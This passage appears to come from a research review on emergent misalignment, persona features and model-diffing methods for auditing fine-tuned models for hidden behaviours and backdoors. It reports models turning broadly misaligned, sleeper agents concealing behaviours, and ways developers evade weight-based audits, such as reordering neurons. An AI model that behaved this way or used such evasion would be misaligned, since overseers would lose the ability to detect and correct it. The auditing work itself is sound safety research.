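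Wang and colleagues also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. It too became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or another character. Because a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a full example answer, the researchers suspected that training had drawn on a representation already in the model.

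### Comparing features before and after

To look for that representation, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the raw pretrained model behind GPT-4o, using pretraining text.
2. They ran 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers through the chat model and its derivatives. For each latent j they computed Δ_j, its average activation after fine-tuning minus its average before.
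3. They ranked the latents by Δ_j, averaged over nine misaligned derivatives, and kept the top 1,000.
4. They steered the original chat model with each of these latents and looked for an increase in misaligned answers. They then steered the misaligned derivatives in the opposite direction and looked for a decrease.

They identified the ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly while allowing at most 10% incoherent answers. The most effective was number 10 in the ranking, which they call the "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining text, it activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats, it activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or satire.

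The ten latents differ in their effects. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with a satire latent caused factual errors. No single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour seen in any of the fine-tuned models. Steering against the toxic persona latent almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but was less effective in the model trained on bad legal advice.

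The increase in the toxic persona latent's activation separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and measuring it took only one prompt. The latent also gave early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples, misaligned answers appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was already substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. Its activation also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

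Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit, because they already knew which behaviour to explain and had prompts that elicited it. When they ranked latents by their change on the fine-tuning data instead, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, where an auditor might well have noticed them. But the steering step still needs a test for the bad behaviour, and the study does not establish how often the toxic persona latent would rise in harmless derivatives from other developers.

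A small amount of further training reversed most of the misalignment. According to OpenAI, 120 examples of secure code brought the insecure-code model back to 0% misalignment on the main test. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% after 35 training steps. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The quick recovery would be surprising if training on insecure code had erased the features behind good behaviour.

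### Replication in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. For a stricter comparison, they fine-tuned one copy on harmful advice and another on good advice for each subject, then subtracted the second copy's latent activations from the first's. This should cancel out changes caused by the subject alone.

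Models fine-tuned on harmful advice about medicine, law or security gave misaligned answers in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with at most 0.42% for those fine-tuned on good advice. In all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active after training on harmful advice than after training on good advice. An earlier replication that selected features differently had already found three of the four effective features in Llama and one in Qwen.

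About a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues chose for steering made an aligned model misaligned. Steering Gemma 3 with one jailbreak feature produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. As a control, they steered three of the models with features picked at random from the same lists of most-changed features. On average, the highest misalignment rate for these was 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. Most of the 200 most-changed features had no obvious connection to alignment, and the size of a feature's change did not predict its effect. An auditor who ranks features by change therefore still has to interpret them and test them by steering.

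Some features became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examined the 1,000 latents in GPT-4o whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Several respond to explanations, answers or practical advice. The latent with the largest drop fires most strongly on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. Restoring its activation by steering brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned derivative tested.

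Suppressing these latents in the original model often did little to make it misaligned, so OpenAI describes them as protective, unlike the persona latents, which can cause misalignment on their own. Vetter and colleagues found similar decreases in features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

### A new tendency built from old features

Looking for new features is not enough, because a search for derivative-only latents could miss the toxic persona latent. Its direction came from a dictionary trained before the fine-tuning. Steering the original chat model with it produced malicious answers, so that model's later layers could already use it. After fine-tuning, the latent became more active on ordinary questions. It was repurposed through new triggers, as with the hospital model's error feature.

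Nadaf provides the best evidence that the necessary structure exists before the harmful training. He ran the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations between the two prompts gave a small set of directions, or *subspace*, for each of four subjects. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 by chance.

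He then removed this persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the model that had never been fine-tuned made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, whereas adding a random vector of the same length made none misaligned.

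This evidence has important limits. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the model may have lost the ability to represent any bad character. Removing it after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The subspace also came from a model that had already had chat training, so it may not have formed during pretraining. Wang and colleagues' dictionary is better evidence on that point because it was trained on the raw model.

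These studies, like the Delta-Crosscoder's results on harmful advice, are strong evidence that existing features can carry a broad new tendency to give harmful answers. They provide less evidence about objectives in a stricter sense, because the tests mostly consist of single answers and do not show a model pursuing a goal over many steps.

### Why the effect spreads

According to the persona explanation, training on bad advice makes a bad character more active in the model because such a character is more likely to give bad advice, so activating it reduces the training error. The character's other habits then also appear in the model's behaviour. Steering shows that persona features can cause this broad behaviour, but it doesn't explain why training strengthens them.

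Nadaf tested this by calculating the first training step on insecure code, with and without educational requests. The step without those requests pushed the model more towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions, and the difference was in this direction for 69% of 75 groups of prompts. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect common to both datasets, and a first step on harmless chat pushed the model further in the same direction than either. Implied intent therefore seems to matter, though it explains little of the initial movement.

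Minegishi and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Suppose fine-tuning moves an activation by α along the direction for insecure code, d_insecure. The reading of any other feature j then changes by approximately

Δf_j ≈ α (d_j · d_insecure).

If the directions for the insecure-code feature and a toxic feature each have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.2, strengthening the insecure-code feature by 5 also raises the toxic feature by 1. At a similarity of 0.05, the toxic feature rises by only 0.25.

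To test this, the researchers used SAEs to find the 100 latents most associated with insecure code, secure code and toxic text, and measured how close the nearest pairs were:

| Model | Secure–toxic similarity | Insecure–toxic similarity | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 6 |
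| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 81 |

Insecure code is closer to toxic text in every model, and wrong advice on health, careers and law shows the same pattern in Gemma-2 2B. Within the Gemma family, closer features also go with more misalignment. This relationship does not hold across families, since Llama has the highest similarity but far fewer misaligned answers than GPT-OSS. Minegishi and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational, because they did not move the features closer together or further apart. The educational control is also hard for a simple version of the theory to explain, because it uses the same code. The features that matter would have to depend on how the user frames the request.

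*The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, examines which part of the prompt the behaviour is tied to. The chat template around each question often opens with a standard system message. During training on bad financial advice, this message appears before every bad answer. The model can therefore attach the behaviour to the message, which also precedes questions on other topics.

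The researchers tested this by copying attention data from the base model into the misaligned one for only the tokens before the user's question. On general questions, this raised the average alignment score from 40.8 to 90.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.7 to 86.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Just replacing some of the opening tokens with similar ones raised Qwen's average to 73.2, while doing the same to the question gave an average of 36.7. The opening tokens come before the question, so their activations cannot depend on what the user asks.

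The location differs between models. In Qwen3-8B, copying the opening tokens did not help, but copying the tokens between the question and the answer did. Misalignment could also develop when the researchers removed the opening text from training. The evidence therefore supports a role for shared template tokens in general, and an auditor should not assume that the same position matters in every model.

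A result from Vetter and colleagues may fit this explanation. They found web documents that strongly activated the persona features, such as stories about villains, but fine-tuning on them did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning did reliably cause it when they used question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material. The cause could be the format or, just as plausibly, the model-written wording.

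These explanations are largely compatible. Training could strengthen a persona feature because that feature lies close to features of the bad data, and template tokens could carry it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tendency stored in the template may be a persona. OpenAI's assistant latent also suggests this, because it fires on the marker before each answer. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* argues from behavioural measurements for another account, in which the model's handling of different personas breaks down. Measuring the persona features before and after copying the template data would show whether the template carries them.

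### Acting on features during training

Each explanation suggests a way to prevent the spread. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, select 20 latents that can both cause and reverse misalignment, then penalise changes in them during fine-tuning. For latents that rise with misalignment, the loss is

L = L_SFT + λ · average of Σ max(0, z_j − z_j,base)².

L_SFT is the ordinary training loss, z_j is the latent's activation in the model under training, and z_j,base is its activation in a frozen copy of the base model. For latents whose activation falls with misalignment, the difference is reversed. The penalty is zero unless a latent moves in the harmful direction, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

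Minegishi and colleagues filter the data instead. They took a mixture of secure and insecure code and removed the half whose features were closest to toxic ones. Zhao and colleagues' method, TReFT, penalises changes in the attention data for the template's opening tokens. The studies use different models and measures, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable:

| Method and test | Effect on misalignment | Cost |
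|---|---|---|
| BLOCK-EM, Llama-3.1-8B, average of six subjects | 93% fewer misaligned answers | 2.7 points more incoherence, 4.1% worse on the trained task |
| Geometry-based filtering, Gemma-2 2B, code | from 87 to 57 misaligned answers | slightly worse prediction of insecure code |
| TReFT, Llama-3.1-8B, bad legal advice | general alignment score from 47.5 to 85.6 | the trained behaviour is weaker, with an alignment score of 27.7 on legal questions instead of 13.3 |

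The 20 latents in BLOCK-EM came from a model trained on bad financial advice, but penalising them also worked for other subjects. Penalising random latents did not produce the full effect. This supports the idea that models trained on different kinds of bad data use some of the same features.

Filtering gives weaker support to the geometric theory. Removing the examples picked out by the geometric method left 57 misaligned answers, compared with 84 after removing random examples, so the choice of examples matters. But removing the examples a language model picked out as harmful worked almost as well, leaving 59. Both methods may work simply because they remove more of the insecure code.

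The natural alternative to TReFT, mixing good examples from other subjects into the training data, raised the general score only to 64.1. Applying TReFT's penalty to all tokens gave a score of 91.5, but the model hardly learned the bad legal advice. Applying it only to the opening tokens seems to be a better compromise because they contain nothing specific to the question.

When training with BLOCK-EM continued for more epochs (passes through the data), misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers above the penalised one, so it can return without changes to those layers. A new search at the penalised layer found other latents that could steer misalignment, and penalising these as well kept the rate of misalignment lower. A monitor that tracks only the original 20 latents could therefore miss misalignment that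 returns after long training.

Pushing against a persona direction can even increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied such a direction in Qwen2.5 models. Nadaf reports that steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from it during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. The proposed explanation is that training compensates for the constant push. The result comes from one run per condition, but it is a good reason to test each intervention by its effect on behaviour.

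### Misalignment that needs a cue

A low rate on standard questions may also mean that the misalignment now appears only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three common treatments: mixing bad data with good, training on good data afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, such as a statement that the model is malicious. The developer omits this instruction when the model is in use.

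All three treatments reduced misalignment on standard questions. The researchers then added cues that resembled the training data, such as a system prompt with instructions to format the answer as a Python string. The questions were still unrelated to code.

| Training | Model | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
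| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| insecure code requested for education | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies one of the original controls. In GPT-4.1, the educational requests that had seemed to prevent emergent misalignment partly restricted it to prompts that mention teaching and legitimate purposes. In GPT-4o, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned under the same cue. Later training on ordinary chats worked much better than mixing, but even 10,000 examples did not remove the misalignment completely.

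The cues that bring back a suppressed behaviour can be hard to guess. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer personal questions as Hitler would when the prompt had a particular format. Inoculating the model, by adding an instruction to the training prompts to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, usually suppressed this. With the instruction back in the prompt, the model gave its name as Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% without inoculation. In some training runs, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back.

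The piggyback hypothesis plausibly explains this pattern. In a mixed dataset, the standard template comes before both good and bad answers, so it no longer predicts which kind to give. A request for code still predicts this, so the model can attach the broad misbehaviour to that cue instead.

Dubiński and colleagues did not test BLOCK-EM, geometry-based filtering or TReFT, so it is unknown whether these methods leave the same problem. Nadaf's closest test suggests that some interventions on features might leave it. After he edited the persona subspace out of a trained model's weights, a prompt like those used for inoculation still shifted the model towards misaligned answers.

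Monitoring the toxic persona latent could miss the same misalignment that behavioural tests miss if the latent rises only when a cue is present. Its early rise at 5% bad data is encouraging, but Wang and colleagues did not compare prompts with and without cues. Running both kinds of prompt through a model trained on mixed data would show whether the latent depends on the cue. An auditor also needs some idea of which cues to try, and differences in activations can sometimes help by revealing what the training data was about.

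## Recovering what a model was fine-tuned to do

An auditor often receives a fine-tuned model without its training data. If the base model is available, the auditor can subtract its activations, outputs or weights from those of the fine-tuned model and look for the training objective in the difference. Any of these comparisons can reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning, sometimes from unrelated text. They are much less reliable when a behaviour appears only after a trigger, or when developers mixed its training data with a broad range of other data.

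### Differences in activations

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced the *Activation Difference Lens* (ADL), the rival method that the Delta-Crosscoder roughly matched. The researchers run 10,000 samples of general text through both models and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens. For each token position j, they compute

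δ_j = average of (h_der,j − h_base,j) over the 10,000 texts.

Averaging the activation differences between the base and fine-tuned models over many texts can reveal a small but constant change. Suppose fine-tuning shifts every activation by 0.5 along some direction, while the differences vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 5. This variation hides the shift in a single text, but averaging over 10,000 texts reduces the standard deviation to 5/√10,000 = 0.05, a tenth of the shift. Crosscoders tend to leave out shifts this small.

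The next step is to translate δ into words. The *logit lens* applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to δ, as if it had come from the last layer, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. *Patchscope* gives the model a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself, inserts a multiple of δ at the last token and records the model's next prediction. Patchscope worked better. For most kinds of model organism, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens related to the fine-tuning subject. These figures come from the best token position for each organism, which an auditor would not know in advance.

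The researchers also steered the derivative with the largest multiple of δ that left its answers coherent. One organism was a Qwen model fine-tuned on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about coffee for cat lovers.

To measure how useful this information is, the researchers gave it to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what each organism had learned. The 33 organisms were built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained to treat false facts from invented documents as true, six had been trained on harmful advice, six to give hints about a secret word, and one to express a love of cats. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the broad subject, and higher grades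 required specific details.

| What the agent received | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With ADL, the agent was more than twice as good at finding the broad objective. By the paper's count, it was also over 30 times as good at finding details, a ratio this large because the agent almost never found them without ADL. Even with ADL, it missed most of the details in 70% of cases. The agent also had little need for ADL when testing the secret-word models, because they openly played their guessing game in conversation.

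The researchers attribute the constant shift to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a permanent push towards cakes reduces the training error. They tested this by replacing only the part of the derivative's activation along δ with the base model's. All three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them, a Qwen and a Llama model, became better at predicting ordinary text. The Gemma model did not, probably because its activations had changed so much that replacing them along any direction did some damage.

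ADL doesn't require the exact base model. For ten of the organisms, the researchers subtracted the raw pretrained model from the derivative, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent did about as well as before. An auditor who has only an earlier ancestor of a derivative may therefore learn something from it. However, the result also shows how strongly narrow training stands out against broad training, which is the kind real derivatives receive.

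### Differences in outputs

ADL needs access to activations. *Diff Mining*, a method from Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, needs only the logits for the next token. For a token v and a context x, the basic quantity is

Δ_v(x) = logit_der,v(x) − logit_base,v(x).

With the recommended settings, the auditor takes the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 general texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. For each context, the auditor lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks all tokens by how many lists they appear in.

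This can reveal changes far too small to notice in the model's answers. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" in a sentence about tax law from one in a million to 20 in a million. The model will still almost never write "cake" there, but the word's logit has risen by about 3. If the same happens in thousands of unrelated sentences, "cake" reaches the top of the ranking.

A single ranking mixes everything the model learned. To separate the subjects, Kocher and colleagues put the largest increases into a matrix M, with one row per context and one column per token, and approximate it as M ≈ WH, where no entry may be negative. Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group appears in each context. They tried this on a model trained on false claims about baking and code comments. One of the five groups contained baking words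 in English and Chinese, and another mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents. An auditor has to expect traces of formatting like these in the results.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL using the ADL study's grading scheme. They varied the training data from only fine-tuning text to a mixture with twice as much general text as fine-tuning text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and the agent wrote better descriptions of the fine-tuning when using it.

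A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B whose developers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then to conceal those beliefs. In a single pass, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. One token was "chocolate", from the belief that reward models rate recipes higher when they contain chocolate, even if it doesn't suit the dish.

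The tokens reveal subjects more than behaviours. "Kotlin" ranked fifth, but nobody could infer from it that the model believed reward models penalise nullable types in that programming language. Kocher and colleagues could also match "math" and "Tech" to planted beliefs because they had the list of those beliefs, and these tokens would have been much less informative to someone without it.

The results also depend on the text used in the analysis. Spanish and multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, and school mathematics problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. This is a reason to repeat the analysis on text from every setting where the derivative model will be used.

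*Adversarial decoding*, from *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, amplifies logit differences while the model writes, so the auditor gets whole answers and not just a list of tokens. In the simplest form of such amplification, the model chooses its next token by

logit_der + α (logit_der − logit_reference).

Suppose the derivative gives "salt" a logit of 6 and "chocolate" a logit of 2, while the reference gives them 6 and −1. With α = 2, "salt" stays at 6, but "chocolate" rises to 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 and becomes the more likely token. Kocher and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of this idea, if the relevant tokens start with very low probability, the α needed to bring them out may also make the text incoherent.

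### Differences in weights

The weight difference ΔW = W_der − W_base doesn't depend on any choice of text, but for a large model it consists of billions of numbers. *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) breaks each matrix of differences into a sum of simple parts, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v and produces one output direction u, with strength σ. *SVD rank truncation*, the second method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, keeps only the part with the largest σ. If the strengths are 6, 2 and 1, that part accounts for 36/41, or 88%, of the matrix's total squared size. Adding only this part to the base weights would preserve a planted behaviour if it dominates the weight change, and would discard most of the incidental effects of training.

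The researchers tested both methods on AuditBench, a set of 56 model organisms with 14 planted behaviours, all trained not to confess. SVD rank truncation did substantially better than earlier methods on organisms trained on synthetic documents, but hardly better than the baseline on those trained on example conversations. Adversarial decoding performed as well as SVD rank truncation. It also worked when a model with a safety prompt replaced the base model as the reference. The researchers take this as a sign that fine-tuning suppresses safety-related tokens but leaves them recoverable.

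Some methods interpret the strongest directions one at a time. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses them to monitor a model in operation by flagging any prompt whose activations line up with one of the directions much more closely than harmless prompts do. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) report in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that this stopped up to 100% of requests containing a backdoor's trigger, with fewer than 1% false alarms.

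The directions are a poor guide to whether a change is harmful. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) adapted the same decomposition to distinguish harmful from harmless LoRA fine-tunes. The average AUC was only 0.57 to 0.66, and for backdoored models it was 0.46, no better than guessing. A weight difference can help an auditor find out what a model learned, but the auditor can't rely on a classifier built on this decomposition to judge whether the model should have learned it.

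Petrowitsch and colleagues translate weight directions into tokens. The logit lens does this badly for middle layers because it leaves out the later layers' effect on the direction. The *Jacobian lens* (J-lens) first multiplies the direction by a matrix J, the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final activation. A refinement, the J++-lens, averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups with incoherent results. In all 12 of their comparisons, the J++-lens ranked words related to a planted behaviour higher than the logit lens did.

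### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, leave the interpretation to the model. Their method, *Diff Interpretation Tuning*, trains a LoRA that an auditor adds to a derivative before asking what it was trained on. To build it, they fine-tune many copies M_i of one base model on known topics y_i. They then train a single adapter A to minimise

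L = average over i of −log P(y_i | q, M_i + A),

where q is the question "What topic were you trained on?" The adapter stays the same while the fine-tunes change, so it can reduce the loss only by learning to express whatever each fine-tune contains.

Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tuned models, each of which brought up its own topic when the prompt contained a secret code. One compared language models to basketball stars, but only after the right three digits. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100, where its answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale. Asking the fine-tuned models directly gave an average of 1.21, and having another model guess from 20 ordinary conversations gave 1.38. The auditor doesn't need the code, and the adapter still averaged 4.58 when the researchers hid the topics behind a different trigger, an invisible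 character at a random place in the prompt.

The adapter was trained only on rank-1 LoRAs, the simplest kind. It also worked on higher-rank LoRAs and on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B, but it scored lower on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

These high scores come from an unusually favourable test, in which every hidden behaviour was to mention a topic and the adapter had been trained on thousands of similar cases. The kind of answer it learned to give might not fit a tendency to conceal errors or favour one supplier. The adapter also works for only one base model, so producing the thousands of fine-tunes needed to train it is most worthwhile for a base with many public derivatives. Its output is only a sentence generated by a model, so an auditor would have to confirm it by other means.

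### Comparing neurons one by one

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base models neuron by neuron. Each neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart at the same position in the base. The neurons can therefore be compared directly, without the feature matching needed when each model has a separately trained dictionary.

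Shone and Dunlap examined model organisms with backdoors, emergent misalignment and *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait from apparently unrelated data. They conclude that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons had learned in pretraining. They also built auditing methods that identify the trained behaviour from the weights, and report that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

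Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neurons make more sense if you look at what they add to the output. Many researchers had given up on neurons because a single one can fire on several unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel, but in both cases it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

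Examining a neuron's triggers separately from its output vector helps show whether fine-tuning has repurposed the neuron. If the vector has barely changed but the neuron now fires on insurance claims, fine-tuning has given an old function new triggers. The conclusion about reuse is limited to the kinds of model Shone and Dunlap tested. Those models were trained narrowly, which puts little pressure on a model to develop new functions, so the results don't show what happens over long training in an unfamiliar domain.

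They also studied public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, consistent with the experiments on small transformers in which suppressed capabilities survived.

### Behaviours that wait for a trigger

An average difference on ordinary text can easily miss a backdoor. If a secret trigger phrase shifts the activation by 10 but appears in only one text in a million, the average shift over a very large collection is 0.00001, and the 10,000 texts ADL uses probably don't contain the phrase. When ADL or Diff Mining does find a backdoor, it is because imprecise training also made the hidden behaviour slightly more likely without the trigger.

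Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this with five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. The hidden behaviours included a fixed reply, a topic worked into normal answers and compliance with harmful requests. They trained one backdoor in two ways, which gave six models. They then trained a second version of each model with a penalty for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. For every model, they checked how high each method ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour.

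On the unmodified backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method. On the penalised versions, relevant words fell far down the rankings of both Diff Mining and ADL, but results from the weight difference barely worsened. When the weight difference was translated with the J++-lens, its first ten tokens included a relevant word in 11 of the 12 models.

A developer can evade weight comparisons in other ways. Reordering the neurons in an MLP block, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's behaviour, but subtracting one model's weights from the other's then compares unrelated neurons. A developer can also train only the matrices that read from the residual stream, which leaves the ones that write to it unchanged. Both tricks hid the backdoors from the weight-based methods but not from ADL or Diff Mining. No single method withstood both these tricks and the evasion described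 earlier, and a developer could presumably combine them. Reordering should also work against the neuron comparison, although an auditor might undo it by matching neurons with similar output vectors.

Scoring these tests also requires knowing which word to look for. An auditor wouldn't know the word and would have to notice that one token in a list doesn't belong.

Some methods look for the trigger itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how strongly each layer's weight change responds to every token in the vocabulary. A token's embedding poorly approximates the input to a later layer such as layer 20, so the method records the token's typical input at each layer of the base model. Recording these inputs for 50,000 tokens takes under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The auditor can reuse them for every model derived from that base, without running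 the suspect model. Ranking tokens by their raw response is unreliable because some tokens align with the main directions of weight change in any fine-tune of the same base.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a similar ranking, and it placed the trigger first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. But the trigger ranked just as high in control models they trained on the same prompts, trigger included, with normal answers. The ranking shows what the derivative learned to detect, so the auditor still has to put the candidate into a prompt and check how the derivative responds.

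The comparison is easier with a harmless counterpart to the suspect model, though an outside auditor will seldom have one. *SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors that make AI agents secretly use software tools, and compared each poisoned model with one trained the same way on only the clean half of the data. At both sizes tested, the poisoned model's weights had moved further from the base model's than the clean model's had. The two models' activations on 500 prompts without the trigger were clearly separable at 8 billion parameters but only barely at 4 billion.

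*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) proposes building a comparison model by training a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, so that it copies the ordinary effects of fine-tuning. The remaining differences between the two models are concentrated in the hidden behaviour. The researchers report that these differences also appear on some prompts where the backdoor doesn't yet fire, so they can help guide a search for the trigger.

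### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes could detect sleeper agents. The researchers built the probes from generic pairs of contrasting texts, so they did not need examples of the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the probes as detecting when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, though building one requires some idea of what the misbehaviour will be.

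*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether the same kind of direction could also disable a backdoor. The researchers built the direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post and used it to steer 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the models. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a user who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

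The two results are compatible because a probe can read information that doesn't drive the behaviour, as with the probe for truth in Gemma. A probe also has nothing to detect until somebody sends the trigger. It can therefore detect when a backdoor is triggered in a deployed model, but an auditor can't use it to find out beforehand that the backdoor exists.

Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a good score after steering is not enough to show that the model still works.

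Other researchers try to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour or internals. Sleeper agents tend to memorise their poisoned training data and can reproduce some of it. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) combines this leaked data with the unusual attention patterns and outputs that appear when a trigger is present. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad action, searched for steering vectors that cause it, and used SAE latents to work out what circumstance each vector represents. They looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year. The search succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

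*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of techniques on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A flag may be enough for a buyer, who can reject the model, but it doesn't help a developer who has to find out what went wrong.

### How realistic the test models are

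Most of the successes above come from models that had learned one thing from a concentrated dataset. The ADL paper, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, raises this objection itself and tests it by mixing growing amounts of general web text into 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding one part general text to ten parts fine-tuning text weakened the trace considerably. With equal parts, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2.

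The trace may have faded partly because the models learned less, since the false beliefs also weakened as more general text was mixed in, especially in Llama. Some of the loss is specific to ADL, because Diff Mining still worked better on the same kind of mixtures. ADL also revealed little or no trace in models with ordinary chat training. Vision-language models fine-tuned for a whole domain fell in between, with traces that were fainter but partly readable with ADL.

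In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of how a model learned a behaviour from the effect of how strongly it shows it. They built 61 model organisms (models deliberately given a known behaviour) from two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, using three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. Six of their seven methods trained a finished chat model on example conversations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh built the quirk into the preference data from OLMo's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

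They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. On other prompts, the quirks appeared in only 0.14% of answers on average. They then tried to identify the quirks with the logit lens, the J-lens, steering, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

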